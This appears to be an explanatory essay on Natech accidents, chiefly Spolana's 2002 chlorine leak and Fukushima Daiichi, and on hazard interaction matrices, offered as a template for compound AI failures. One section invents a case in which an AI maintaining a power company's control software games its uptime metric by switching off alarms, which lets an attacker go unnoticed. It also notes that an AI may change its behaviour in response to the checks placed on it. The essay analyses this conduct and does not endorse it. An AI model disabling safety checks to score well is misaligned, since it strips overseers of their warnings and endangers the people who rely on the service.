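# Natech and multi-hazard interaction analysis as a template for compound AI failures

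## What Natech accidents and compound AI failures are

A Natech accident is a technological accident, such as a fire, explosion or toxic release, triggered by a natural hazard. The word combines "natural" and "technological". In August 2002, for example, heavy rain over Central Europe caused the river Elbe to flood the Spolana chemical plant at Neratovice, near Prague. The plant had prepared for a 100-year flood, which has about a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. The water rose 1.3 m above that level, and more than 80 tonnes of toxic chlorine escaped.

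Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause accidents with a similar structure. An AI system may act against its developers' intentions while people are using AI to do harm, or while two states are close to war, and one of these dangers may worsen another. The methods engineers developed for Natech accidents could be a template for analysing such compound AI failures.

The accident record kept by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes the sequence at Spolana. Five 80 m³ tanks stood in the storehouse, each in a concrete basin large enough to hold the tank's entire contents. One tank was full, with about 85 tonnes of chlorine. The other four were at most a fifth full, and some held only leftover gas. A submerged tank of that size displaces roughly 80 tonnes of water, so the full tank was too heavy to float and stayed in place. The emptier tanks floated off their foundations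 and pushed up the walkway above them, which caught the full tank's valves and tore them off. The basins could not catch the spill because floodwater had already filled them.

According to the official accident report, which the Joint Research Centre holds alongside its own record, the plant kept two tanks permanently empty as an emergency reserve. The tanks that floated were empty, so a precaution against ordinary leaks probably helped to cause this one. A smaller release followed on 23 August, after the water had gone down. Workers were pumping chlorine out of a damaged tank into another that still hung in the bent walkway. The second tank sank as it filled, and the walkway broke its inlet pipe.

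Nobody died, because most of the chlorine went into the floodwater and people had already left the site (Krausmann and Necci, 2021, *Thinking the unthinkable*). Several hundred kilograms reached the air in each of the two leaks, according to Radio Prague's report at the time (Horakova, *Spolana management stripped of powers following chlorine leaks*).

Sources differ on how foreseeable the flood was. The authorities had not forecast one this severe, and Krausmann and Necci cite an account by Hudec and Lucš in which the water came from an unexpected direction and faster than in any flood of the previous hundred years. Krausmann and Necci reply that similar floods had happened in the area before, though their source is a personal communication, not a published flood record. According to the campaign group Greenpeace, the company told the public in December 2001 that even a 100-year flood would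 not threaten its dioxin-contaminated buildings, which were separate from the chlorine store. The flood eight months later was bigger than that, and dioxins also leaked into the Elbe.

### What sets a Natech accident apart

Most writers credit the term "Natech" to Showalter and Myers, who published *Natural disasters in the US as release agents of oil, chemicals* in 1994. *Natural Hazards as the Cause of Toxic Spills in the United States* (Showalter, 1995) traces "na-tech" to a 1992 publication by the same pair. For the 1994 study, they reviewed the literature and surveyed the emergency management agencies of all 50 US states. They concluded that combined events were becoming more frequent while preparations for them remained cursory. Showalter partly blames "agent-specific" planning, in which an agency had one plan for floods and another for chemical releases, but rarely one for a flood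 that causes a chemical release.

A natural hazard can trigger a Natech accident without being a disaster itself. An earlier review of practice in the European Union, which Krausmann and Necci summarise, found that lightning and low temperatures were badly underestimated as triggers, while high winds and earthquakes were overestimated.

An ordinary industrial accident usually begins at one point, such as a corroded pipe or a wrongly set valve. An earthquake or flood affects every tank at a site, and every site in the region, within the same few hours. The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in 2011 led to both fires and explosions at oil refineries and the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. The United Nations disaster office's *Natech Hazard and Risk Assessment* (UNISDR, 2017) therefore advises analysts to allow for simultaneous releases from several installations and from several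 parts of the same one.

The event that starts the accident can also disable the safeguards. A safeguard, which engineers also call a barrier, is any technical or organisational measure that prevents an accident or limits its harm. UNISDR calls it a misconception that safeguards against conventional accidents are enough for Natech accidents, because a flood or an earthquake can damage the sensors, alarms, dikes and sprinklers along with the tanks. The same event can also cut off the electricity, water and telephones that the surviving safeguards depend on. After the 2002 flood exposed such weaknesses at Spolana, the plant put gas detectors high up inside the storehouse, gave them their own power supply, and altered the exhaust system to draw chlorine from the upper part of the building so that it would work with the basins under water.

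Many of the people who would normally deal with a chemical leak are already working on the natural disaster. *Preparedness of SEVESO establishment for NATECH accident* (Sikorova, Blazkova and Nedelka, 2025) reports that the fire service deployed up to a third of the country's firefighters when the Czech Republic flooded again in September 2024. At Spolana in 2002, there were enough staff and equipment, but the chlorine hampered their work in the flooded area, according to the Joint Research Centre's record. The usual advice to the public may also fail, because people cannot drive away from a toxic cloud on flooded roads, and they cannot safely wait indoors if an earthquake has weakened the building and aftershocks are still coming.

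The harm can be avoided. Sikorova and colleagues credit the lessons of the 1997 and 2002 floods with keeping chemical losses small in 2024, although one of them works for the Czech fire service, so this is partly a self-assessment. They also recommend a measure directly relevant to Spolana, which is to let water into empty tanks before a flood arrives, if the tanks' design allows it, so that they don't float.

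### Four links between hazards

The United Nations defines a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. *Handbook of Multi-hazard, Multi-Risk Definitions and Concepts* (Gill, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) adopts that wording for MYRIAD-EU, a European research project on hazards that interact. Risk is the loss that could occur over a given period, taking its probability into account. It depends on the hazard, who and what is in its way (exposure), how easily they come to harm (vulnerability) and how well they can cope (capacity). The evacuation at Spolana did not change the hazard, which included 80 tonnes of chlorine, but it cut the risk to life because fewer people were exposed.

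Hazards can be joined in four ways.

Triggering means that one hazard causes another. In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan caused a landslide on the floor of the Gulf of Mexico. The landslide toppled an offshore rig and severed 25 wells. Oil was still leaking from the site when Krausmann and Necci wrote in 2021.

Amplification is a weaker interaction, in which one hazard makes another more likely or more harmful without causing it outright. In January 2000, at Baia Mare in Romania, snow had settled on a reservoir of mining waste that contained cyanide. Rain melted part of the snow, and the meltwater added to the load that the rain put on the dam. The dam had no provision for an emergency discharge, and it failed, releasing about 100,000 m³ of waste.

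In a common-cause failure, one event makes several components or safeguards fail together. In 2017, rain from Hurricane Harvey flooded a chemical plant in Texas that stored organic peroxides, which decompose violently unless they stay cold. The flood knocked out both the main power supply for the cooling and the back-up generators, which were independent on paper but stood on the same flood plain. Staff moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers but could no longer get the trailers out of the water. The peroxides caught fire, and twenty-one people went to hospital.

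The last link is coincidence, which Anticipation Hub's *Multi-hazard risk analysis methodologies* describes as an overlap in space and time between the impacts of two hazards, where neither triggers or depends on the other. For example, an earthquake might happen to strike a town while its river is in flood. Although the two hazards occur independently, the flood may block roads that rescuers need, which would amplify the harm from the earthquake.

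How often an analyst should expect two hazards to occur together depends heavily on which link applies. Suppose that each hazard strikes a site in one year out of a hundred. If they coincide only by chance, both will strike in the same year about once in 10,000 years (0.01 × 0.01). If the first triggers the second half the time, both will strike about once in 200 years (0.01 × 0.5), which is fifty times as often. An analyst who studied each hazard separately could not detect this difference. *Let's define what we mean by 'multi-hazard'*, an essay for the UN's World Conference on Disaster Risk Reduction (WCDRR), objects to collating such single-hazard studies and calling the result "multi-hazard" analysis. The alternative is to identify the links and record them in an interaction matrix, a table that sets every hazard against every other, drawing on surveys such as *Reviewing and visualizing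 the interactions of natural hazards* (Gill and Malamud, 2014), which covers 21 natural hazards.

Researchers do not agree on how many kinds of link there are. Gill and Malamud (2016), in *Hazard interactions and interaction networks*, use three: triggering, increased probability, and "catalysis/impedance". A classification by Tilloy and colleagues, reproduced in *Assessing multiple hazard risks*, slides from the European Commission's Disaster Risk Management Knowledge Centre (DRMKC), has five. One of these, mutual exclusion, is missing from the four above. In mutual exclusion, one hazard makes another less likely. The omission matters little at first to an analyst looking for combinations that do more harm than their parts, but it could matter later, when someone has to decide whether a combination is frequent enough to worry about.

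### Misalignment, misuse and conflict

AI poses different hazards, including misalignment and misuse. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes the two by where the harm originates. A misused system may work exactly as designed, with the intent to harm coming from people, whereas a misaligned system causes harm through its own behaviour and can do so even if everyone involved has good intentions.

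Conflict here means armed conflict between states, or an acute crisis that could lead to it. Treating it as a hazard is unusual. Gill and colleagues note that the United Nations category of human-made hazards does not usually include armed conflict, which falls under international humanitarian law. Their handbook nevertheless gives an example of conflict amplifying another hazard, in the sense used above: a country at war may stop maintaining its drainage channels, which then block up and worsen the landslides that follow heavy rain.

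The three overlap. Grey and Segerie, for instance, discuss autonomous weapons under misuse, though such weapons are most likely to be used in war. It helps to treat conflict as a condition between states, and misuse as something a person or organisation does with a specific system. A state agency's AI-assisted cyberattack during a crisis would then involve both.

Grey and Segerie also expect most real risks to combine these categories. They write that misuse, for example, can enable misalignment by corrupting the process that trains a system. A compound AI failure is harm in which misalignment coincides with misuse or conflict and at least one of them changes the likelihood or effect of another. The practical test is to imagine removing one hazard and ask whether the others would have been just as likely and just as harmful. If a company's AI system orders the wrong spare parts in the same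 week that a swindler uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters, the answer is yes, and the two failures can be analysed separately without losing anything. But two incidents that began independently can still form a compound failure simply because the same few specialists have to respond to both.

An invented case shows the difference. A power company uses an AI system to maintain its control software. The company rates the system on how rarely it interrupts service, and the system has started to switch off alarms that would force an interruption. This is misalignment, since no one asked for it, but it is manageable because engineers review the day's changes every evening and switch the alarms back on. Then a border crisis breaks out with a neighbouring state. The company moves those engineers to its cyber defence team and, to save time, lets the AI system make changes without approval.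 A week later, the neighbour's intelligence service uses another AI system to find weak points and breaks into the network. No alarm sounds because the company's AI system has switched the alarms off, and a city loses its electricity.

Conflict triggered the misuse, since the crisis led the neighbour to attack. Conflict also amplified the misalignment by removing the evening review, and the misalignment amplified the misuse by silencing the alarms. In peacetime the engineers would have restored the alarms within a day. With working alarms, they might have caught the intruder. Someone studying only the AI system would have rated the fault as minor, and someone studying only the company's cyber defences would have assumed the alarms worked.

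Compound AI failures resemble the accident at Spolana, where the basins were sound until the flood filled them, but the engineers' methods may not carry over. The height of a flood does not depend on the height of the flood wall, whereas an attacker looks for gaps in the defences, and an AI system may also change its behaviour in response to the checks placed on it. Which engineering methods still work when the hazards are AI systems and people?

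## How an earthquake and a tsunami disabled Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi accident shows better than most what the engineers' methods are for, which partly determines whether they carry over to AI. Krausmann and Necci call it the "poster child" of Natech accidents. The nuclear power station stands on Japan's Pacific coast, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran its six reactors. On 11 March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 were at full power, while Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down for inspection.

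Most of what follows comes from two reports. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) draws on the plant's alarm records and on interviews with about 600 people, but it is a company's account of its own accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011) gives the preliminary findings of a team of outside experts the agency sent in May 2011. It came out within weeks of the visit, and the experts relied on what Japanese officials and TEPCO could tell them at the time.

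### The first hour

At 14:46 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck about 180 km away. Within about a minute, sensors at the three running reactors detected the shaking, and control rods moved into the cores, stopping the chain reaction. Inserting the rods needs no electricity. The earthquake also cut all six power lines from the grid, so twelve diesel generators started automatically. A thirteenth was out of service for maintenance.

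The station had so far withstood the earthquake. The shaking exceeded the reference level at Units 2, 3 and 5, according to the IAEA, but TEPCO concluded that it had done almost no damage to major safety equipment. The company based this largely on plant records and inspections of Units 5 and 6, because much of the rest of the station was hard to reach. The shift supervisor in charge of Unit 1 thought the reactor was heading for cold shutdown, a stable state in which its water is too cool to boil.

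According to the IAEA, the first wave arrived about 46 minutes after the earthquake. TEPCO describes two waves. The first peaked at 15:27 at a wave meter 1.5 km offshore, and the second, which was much larger, damaged the meter and reached the station at about 15:35. The station's defences allowed for a tsunami of 5.7 m, but the IAEA estimates that the waves were over 14 m high. TEPCO estimates that the tsunami was about 13 m high at the shore, but it found watermarks at up to 15.5 m around Units 1 to 4, where the ground was 10 m above the reference sea level.

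Between 15:37 and 15:41, eleven of the twelve generators stopped supplying power, and only one, at Unit 6, kept running. Units 1 to 5 were now in station blackout, meaning they had no alternating current from the grid or their own generators.

Batteries should have kept the instruments and some valves working, but at Units 1, 2 and 4 the water also reached the panels that distribute battery power. In the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared, the gauges went dark and the alarms stopped. The operators learned why when a soaked colleague came in shouting that seawater was rushing in.

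### Why a reactor needs power after it shuts down

A reactor still produces heat after a shutdown stops fission. Fission leaves behind unstable atoms that release energy as they decay, some almost at once and others over decades. Unless cooling removes this decay heat, the water around the fuel boils off and the uncovered fuel overheats.

In normal operation, electric pumps cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Some circulated water through each reactor, and others, at the shore, drew in the seawater that carried the heat away. The plant also had cooling systems that could run without alternating current. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, in which steam from the reactor passed through pipes in a tank of water higher up the building, condensed, and returned to the reactor by gravity. It could remove decay heat for about eight hours. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by the reactor's own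 steam. But operators still had to open and close the valves on these systems, and the control-room controls for the valves depended on batteries.

Unit 1 failed first, probably because the valves on its condenser closed. The condenser had started automatically at 14:52. Operators shut it off eleven minutes later because it was cooling the reactor faster than the 55°C an hour their procedures allowed, and then opened and closed one valve to hold the pressure steady. When the flood cut the battery power, the detector that closed the condenser's valves if a pipe burst lost power too, and TEPCO infers that this made it signal a burst pipe. As with the empty reserve tanks at Spolana, a precaution against leaks seems to have made things worse. The indicator lamps were out, so nobody in the control room could see whether the valves were open.

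Some battery power came back for a while. At 18:18 the operators opened two of the valves and saw steam above the building, a sign that the condenser was working, but the steam soon stopped. In a later TEPCO simulation reported by the IAEA, the water in Unit 1 fell to the top of the fuel about three hours after the shutdown and had uncovered it completely two hours after that, just before 20:00. At around 21:00, engineers got a water-level gauge working again, and it showed the fuel safely covered. The simulation is an estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the gauge reading was far too high.

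The remaining way to cool Unit 1 was to pump in water from outside. At about 20:00, the pressure in the reactor was still 6.9 megapascals, nearly seventy times atmospheric pressure, which was too high for the fire-protection pump to inject water. The pressure had fallen by the early hours of 12 March, for reasons the IAEA's team could not establish. A fire engine then began injecting fresh water, at 04:00 according to TEPCO and 05:46 according to the IAEA. By then, in the simulation, most of the fuel in the centre of the core had been molten for hours.

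The fuel sits in tubes of zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam at high temperatures and produces hydrogen. At Unit 1, the hydrogen leaked out of the reactor's containment and collected in the reactor building, which exploded at 15:36 on 12 March.

Units 2 and 3 lasted longer. At Unit 3, the battery panels were half a floor higher and stayed dry, and the instruments worked for about 30 hours. Steam-driven pumps supplied the reactor with water until 13 March. When they failed, it took about seven hours for a fire engine to take over, and the building exploded at 11:01 on 14 March. At Unit 2, the operators had restarted the steam-driven pump at 15:39 on the first afternoon, about a minute before the unit lost its last generator. The pump appears to have run for almost three days, although the control room could not confirm this. After it stopped, Unit 2 went about six hours without water.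 Units 1, 2 and 3 all suffered severe core damage.

### What the safeguards had in common

Nuclear engineers rely on "defence in depth", the principle that each layer of protection should work even if the one before it has failed. *Discussion on Station Blackout* (Okamoto, 2021) describes five layers, from preventing abnormal operation to protecting the public once radioactive material has escaped. At Fukushima Daiichi, several of the layers needed electricity, and most of the equipment that supplied it was on low ground or in basements.

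TEPCO's unit-by-unit records match the IAEA's count of thirteen generators, twelve of which were available, and show how each one was lost. Nine of the twelve used seawater for cooling. Five of these, at Units 1, 2 and 3, stopped because water got into them. The other four, at Units 5 and 6, stayed dry but overheated or shut down without cooling, because their seawater pumps stood by the shore on ground only 4 m above the reference level. The IAEA's team described the pumps as totally destroyed, but TEPCO later found most of them still standing and started one on 19 March without repairing it.

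The last three generators were air-cooled and did not need seawater. Two of them, which served Units 2 and 4, stood on the ground floor of a separate building, and the flood did not damage them. But it submerged their switchgear in the basement, the panels that connect a generator to the equipment it powers, so they could not supply power. Only the third, at Unit 6, remained usable, because its air intake was above the water and its switchgear stayed dry.

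The switchgear was a worse weakness than the generators. Water ruined every high-voltage panel at Units 1 to 5, so even if the grid had come back that afternoon, its power could not have reached the pumps in the usual way. TEPCO sent for power-supply trucks within the hour, and the first arrived at about 22:00. Most of the low-voltage panels were also wet, so there were few places to connect the trucks.

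The designers had sensible reasons for this layout. Diesel engines need air and somewhere to send their exhaust, so they could not go inside the airtight reactor buildings. They are also heavy, and heavy machines are safest in an earthquake on a foundation that rests on rock, so the designers put most of them on the lowest basement floor. This helped protect them from earthquakes but exposed them to flooding. Similarly, TEPCO had the site lowered from about 30 m to 10 m to bring the buildings closer to firm rock and to save on digging and on pumping seawater uphill.

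The watertight doors and barriers that TEPCO had fitted in case a pipe burst inside a building also did little against the tsunami. Seawater came in from above, through the louvres that supplied the generators with air, and in some generator rooms the watertight construction then kept it from draining away.

Trouble at one reactor also made things worse at others. Workers had spent the night laying cable from a surviving panel at Unit 2, and they were almost ready to power an injection pump at Unit 1 when Unit 1 exploded. The blast damaged the cable and the fire hoses, and seawater injection did not start until about 19:00. The explosion at Unit 3 disabled a valve needed to relieve pressure in Unit 2's containment. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but it shared an exhaust stack with Unit 3, and hydrogen from Unit 3 probably flowed back through the pipes and caused the explosion at Unit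 4 on 15 March. People on site heard a bang and at about the same time saw a pressure reading at Unit 2 drop to zero. They feared that Unit 2's containment had broken, and about 650 of them left for several hours, while about 70 stayed.

Sharing equipment could also help. The surviving generator at Unit 6 powered Unit 5 as well, and both reactors reached cold shutdown on 20 March. They had been shut down for months before the earthquake and were producing much less decay heat than the others, which gave the operators more time.

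### Why the odds of losing eleven generators were not 6 in 100 trillion

Suppose that an analyst had assessed the twelve generators before the accident. Suppose too that each has a 5% chance of failing when needed, an invented figure, and that each fails or works regardless of the others. There are twelve ways to choose the one survivor, so the probability that exactly eleven fail is

12 × 0.05¹¹ × 0.95 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴,

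or about 6 in 100 trillion. If the station tried to start all twelve once a day, it would wait about 50 billion years, on average, for eleven to fail on the same day. That is more than three times the age of the universe.

The arithmetic is correct, and the 5% may be reasonable for the ordinary faults that stop a diesel engine, such as a flat starter battery or a blocked fuel line. These faults usually affect one engine at a time. On the same assumptions, the chance that all twelve start is 0.95¹², or about 54%. All twelve did start on 11 March, and the analyst would have had no reason to doubt the model in the first 50 minutes.

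The tsunami then flooded the site. Once a basement floods, the probability that each generator in it fails is close to 1. The probability of losing eleven generators was therefore roughly the probability of a flood that high. The analyst's figure leaves out the flood, so it applies only to a station that cannot be flooded.

Suppose that a wave big enough to disable the eleven generators arrives only once in a million years, and that the station needs its generators once a year. Flooding would still cause the loss of eleven generators about 18 million times as often as independent faults would. An extra seawater-cooled generator in the same basement would have cut the calculated chance of losing every generator by a factor of twenty, but it would not have protected the station from the tsunami. Risk analysts have methods for safeguards that fail together, but they can apply these methods only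 if someone has noticed what the safeguards share.

### Three plants that kept their power

The same earthquake and tsunami struck other nuclear plants along the coast. Three of them, Fukushima Daini, Onagawa and Tokai Daini, had reactors running or starting up, and all of those reactors reached cold shutdown. The heights in the table come from TEPCO, which does not use quite the same reference level for every plant. The power information comes from TEPCO, the IAEA and Okamoto.

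| Plant | Ground at main buildings | Tsunami | Power from the grid | Generators lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | 13.1 m | None | 11 of the 12 available |
| Fukushima Daini | 12 m | 9.1 m | One line | 9 of 12 |
| Onagawa | 14.8 m | 13.8 m | One line | 2, both at Unit 2 |
| Tokai Daini | 8.9 m | 5.4 m | None | 1 of 3 |

Fukushima Daini, 12 km to the south, is the most instructive comparison because it lost nearly as many generators. Water ran up a road into the building that housed Unit 1's generators and swamped most of the seawater pumps, so three of the four reactors could no longer discharge heat to the sea. But one grid line still worked, and most of the switchgear in the main buildings was dry, so the operators never needed the three remaining generators. They could read their instruments and follow their procedures for lowering reactor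 pressure and injecting water with other pumps. Meanwhile, workers ran temporary power to the seawater system. Okamoto reports that they restored cooling three days after the tsunami, and concludes that a power supply provides about three days of extra time.

Fukushima Daini was also lucky. According to TEPCO's analysis, two stretches of seabed produced separate tsunami peaks, which happened to combine much more strongly at Fukushima Daiichi. Fukushima Daini's defences allowed for only about 5.2 m, so its designers had not foreseen the wave any better than Fukushima Daiichi's had.

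The tsunami at Onagawa was as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi, but Onagawa's buildings stood higher. The earthquake lowered the ground there by a metre. Okamoto puts the wave at 13 m, which left a margin of about a metre, whereas TEPCO's figure of 13.8 m might leave almost none. Some water still leaked in through trenches and disabled two generators. A switchgear panel at Unit 1 also caught fire, but the safety systems did not use it. One grid line survived, and the remaining damage was manageable.

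Tokai Daini lost all grid power and depended on its three generators. Water leaked in and stopped the seawater pump that cooled one of them, but the other two were enough. In 2002 the plant's estimated maximum tsunami was 4.86 m. In 2007 a model from the local prefecture gave 5.72 m, and the plant's owner raised the walls around the pumps. If TEPCO's figure of 5.4 m for the 2011 wave is comparable, the wave was above the old estimate and below the new one. Okamoto gives 6 m, so the margin is uncertain, and the leak shows that the protection was incomplete.

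All three plants were damaged, but each kept at least one source of alternating current and enough dry switchgear to use it. Each could also still send some heat to the sea or had time to restore the equipment for doing so. A fifth plant, Higashidori, lost both the grid and its emergency generators after an aftershock on 7 April. Its only reactor was already shut down for maintenance when the earthquake struck on 11 March.

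### Whether TEPCO should have seen it coming

TEPCO had estimated the height of a possible tsunami several times. This is what it calculated for Fukushima Daiichi, and what it did next:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest level recorded nearby, from the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m | Seawater pumps at 4 m, main buildings at 10 m |
| 1994 | Review of historical tsunamis, ordered by the government | 3.5 m | No change |
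| 2002 | New standard method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m | Raised pumps by 20 cm, among other measures |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m | Asked the civil engineers' society to study the question |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | 7.8–8.9 m | Searched the coast for old tsunami deposits and asked for further study |
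| 2009 | 2002 method with newer seabed data | 6.1 m | Improved pumps and their seals |

Most of the argument has been about the 15.7 m figure. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, stated that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, including the stretch off Fukushima, where no large one was on record. To estimate the tsunami that such an earthquake might cause, TEPCO's engineers took a model of a historical earthquake from farther north and moved it to the trench off Fukushima. They calculated a wave of 8.4 to 10.2 m at the seawater intake and flooding up to 15.7 m on the south side of Units 1 to 4. The highest flood level that TEPCO recorded around most of those buildings in 2011 was 15.5 m.

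The engineers presented the calculation to two senior managers in June 2008, and again on 31 July with some possible defences. An offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. It might also reflect the wave towards neighbouring communities. The managers decided to ask the civil engineers' society to work out how to treat such earthquakes, and to keep using the 2002 method in the meantime. TEPCO did not make the formal request until June 2009. That month, a geologist on a government panel asked why the company's interim safety report did not mention the Jogan tsunami. The nuclear regulator replied that tsunamis belonged in the final report. On 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake, TEPCO showed both trial calculations to the regulator, which did not order any immediate action.

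In its report, TEPCO calls it "totally unimaginable" that a tsunami would reach the level of the main buildings. This is hard to reconcile with a calculation in its files that showed a tsunami reaching that height. TEPCO says its staff considered the result unrealistic because they had borrowed the earthquake from another region and no accepted model existed for an earthquake off Fukushima. The national disaster-planning council had not included such an earthquake in its plans. Of the experts TEPCO consulted in 2008, one said he would take one into account, and another called it a difficult question. The staff also believed the 2002 method was already cautious, since it produced waves about twice as high, on average, as the largest on record.

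TEPCO's stronger argument is that the 2011 earthquake was not the one in the trial calculation. Several sections of the fault moved together and produced a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, which the government's research body had not anticipated either. The close match between the calculated 15.7 m and the observed 15.5 m is therefore partly a coincidence.

Krausmann and Necci report that the commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called Fukushima a man-made disaster and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", along with a failure of governance by all three. The IAEA's team was milder, finding that TEPCO had underestimated the tsunami and had too few layers of protection against one, and that the regulator had never reviewed and approved the measures taken after 2002. TEPCO maintains that it reported its 2002 results to the government and that the government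 approved them. Both statements may be true, since the government could have approved TEPCO's estimate without the regulator reviewing and approving the work that followed.

Krausmann and Necci ask whether the accident was a "Black Swan", Nassim Taleb's term for an event that nobody could have expected, that has an enormous effect, and that looks predictable only afterwards. They draw on a distinction between events unknown to science, events unknown to the people concerned but known to others, and events those people knew about but dismissed as too improbable. They accept only the first kind as Black Swans, because including the other two would excuse companies that failed to learn or chose to take a risk. By this definition, Fukushima was clearly not a Black Swan, because scientists knew about tsunamis, the coast had a record of them, and TEPCO had even calculated one similar in height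 to the one that struck.

Hardly any tsunami could be a Black Swan under such a strict definition, and TEPCO's defence fits the third version, in which people know of an event but judge it too unlikely to act on. Krausmann and Necci show that the company cannot claim ignorance, but the definition doesn't settle whether TEPCO judged the odds badly, given what seismologists believed in 2008.

TEPCO arguably erred by treating the tsunami hazard as a question about earthquakes. It wanted an agreed model of the fault before deciding how high the wave might be. But flood damage does not increase smoothly with the height of the water. The IAEA's team describes a "cliff edge", where a plant copes up to a certain level and then loses almost everything at once. At Units 1 to 4 that level was not far above 10 m, so the important question was whether water might plausibly exceed it, whatever the cause.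 A government-funded safety organisation had already reported, in 2008 and 2010, that a tsunami high enough to reach a plant of this type would lead to core damage, though it did not consider how likely such a tsunami was.

Approving the breakwater in July 2008 would not have saved the station, because the four-year project would have finished in mid-2012, after the tsunami. Raising the air intakes or moving some of the switchgear out of the basements would probably have been quicker and cheaper, but in its account of the two meetings, TEPCO mentions only breakwaters and seawalls.

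## Listing hazards and filling in an interaction matrix

Probabilistic risk assessments calculate accident frequencies from chains of events and their probabilities. Before 2011, those for Japanese nuclear plants did not cover the kind of accident that struck Fukushima Daiichi, according to ASAMPSA_E, a European project that later reviewed such assessments (CORDIS, *Final Report Summary*). Hazard analysis was also limited elsewhere. The designers of the Paks plant in Hungary originally considered mostly single external hazards, according to *Assessing the Impact of Combined External Events on the Safety of NPP* (Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues, 2022).

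TEPCO had studied both earthquakes and tsunamis. An analyst who fills in an interaction matrix also has to ask, for every pair of hazards, how each might affect the other.

### The procedure

The steps are easy to state:

1. Choose the site or region, and the period of time.
2. List the hazards that could affect it.
3. Give every hazard a row and a column, and ask in each cell whether the row hazard can affect the column hazard.
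4. Where the answer is yes, record how.
5. Note what evidence supports each answer, and how good it is.

The list has to include hazards that begin outside the study area, because hazards cross whatever boundary the analyst chooses. In Guatemala, an earthquake north of the southern highlands can cause landslides inside them, and volcanic mudflows that start in the highlands can flood the coastal plain.

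How much the interactions matter depends on the period being studied. In their 2016 paper on interaction networks, Gill and Malamud report an argument by Marzocchi and colleagues about tsunamis. Most tsunamis follow earthquakes, so a long record of tsunamis already includes those caused by earthquakes. An analyst estimating the number of tsunamis over the next 50 years can use that record as it is, and adding earthquake-triggered tsunamis would count some of them twice. In the hours after an earthquake, however, the long-run average is far too low. Even over 50 years, an analyst estimating losses needs to know that the two hazards tend to arrive close together.

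A list of *n* hazards gives *n*² cells, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The order within a pair matters, since a tropical storm can cause a flood but not the reverse. The diagonal cells, which pair each hazard with itself, also need filling in, because a hazard can trigger more of the same kind, as earthquakes do with aftershocks.

### Reading the earthquake row

In 2014 Gill and Malamud published a global matrix of hazard interactions. It has the same 21 natural hazards on both axes, including floods, landslides, wildfires, geomagnetic storms and impacts from space, so it has 441 cells. They filled 90 of these, about a fifth, after reviewing more than 200 sources.

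A diagonal line divides each cell. Shading in the upper triangle means the row hazard can trigger the column hazard, and shading in the lower triangle means the row hazard can make the column hazard more likely. Of the 90 cells with any shading, 78 have the upper triangle shaded, 75 have the lower, and 63 have both. Dark grey means one occurrence of the row hazard could lead to many occurrences of the column hazard, such as hundreds of landslides, and light grey means it could lead to one or a few.

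The top row is for earthquakes. An earthquake can trigger other earthquakes, usually in large numbers, or a tsunami. It may affect volcanic eruptions, but Gill and Malamud add in a footnote that researchers disagree about the effect. It can trigger landslides, usually many at once, and it weakens slopes, so more landslides are likely for months or years afterwards.

An earthquake can lead to a flood through other hazards. In 1976, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in Guatemala triggered landslides that blocked rivers, and the water rose behind them. Gill and Malamud plot this in two steps, from the earthquake row to the landslide column and then from the landslide row to the flood column. An earthquake can also lower the ground, as one did at Onagawa, and make later flooding more likely.

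The accident at Fukushima Daiichi involved at least two of these links. The earthquake caused the tsunami. According to Decker, Brinkman and Raimond (2017) in *Hazards and hazard combinations relevant for the safety of nuclear power plants*, it also triggered a landslide that cut off the plant's grid power.

Shading shows only that an interaction is possible, so Gill and Malamud also graded what they knew about each one. They explain in *Characterising Natural Hazard Interactions to Support Multi-Hazard Approaches to Hazard Management* that they noted case studies for 74 of the 90 interactions. They sorted the interactions into three levels by how well someone who knows about the first hazard could describe the second, including its place, time and size. They also sorted them into five categories by how the two hazards' intensities are related.

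They graded the 78 triggering relationships on a nine-point scale that combines how far the two hazards overlap in space with how likely the second is to follow. A storm that triggers a landslide scores high on both measures, while a landslide that triggers a volcanic eruption scores low on both. These grades are global, and local geology or building practice could change them.

### When a third hazard changes the link

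Triggering and increased probability are hard to tell apart in practice. Gill and Malamud (2016) define them by a threshold. A slope, for instance, gives way once conditions pass a certain point. Heavy rain can push it past that point and trigger a landslide. A wildfire may only bring the slope closer to that point, making a landslide more likely in the next storm.

They accept that the boundary between the two kinds is blurred, and suggest using timing to tell them apart. Landslides in the minutes or days after an earthquake count as triggered. Landslides months later, when monsoon rain falls on slopes the earthquake loosened, count as increased probability. The distinction matters because an emergency manager has to decide both where to send rescuers today and where to let displaced people camp until the rains.

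In Gill and Malamud's third kind of relationship, another factor strengthens the link between two hazards (catalysis) or weakens it (impedance). For example, storms trigger floods more readily where a city has spread over the land, while a tropical storm may make a volcanic eruption less likely to start wildfires. Catalysis and increased probability are both forms of amplification as defined earlier.

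Catalysis does not fit into a matrix, because each cell pairs two hazards and catalysis involves three. Gill and Malamud therefore draw it as a flow diagram. Thick arrows show which hazards trigger others, and thin arrows pointing at the thick ones show what strengthens or weakens that triggering.

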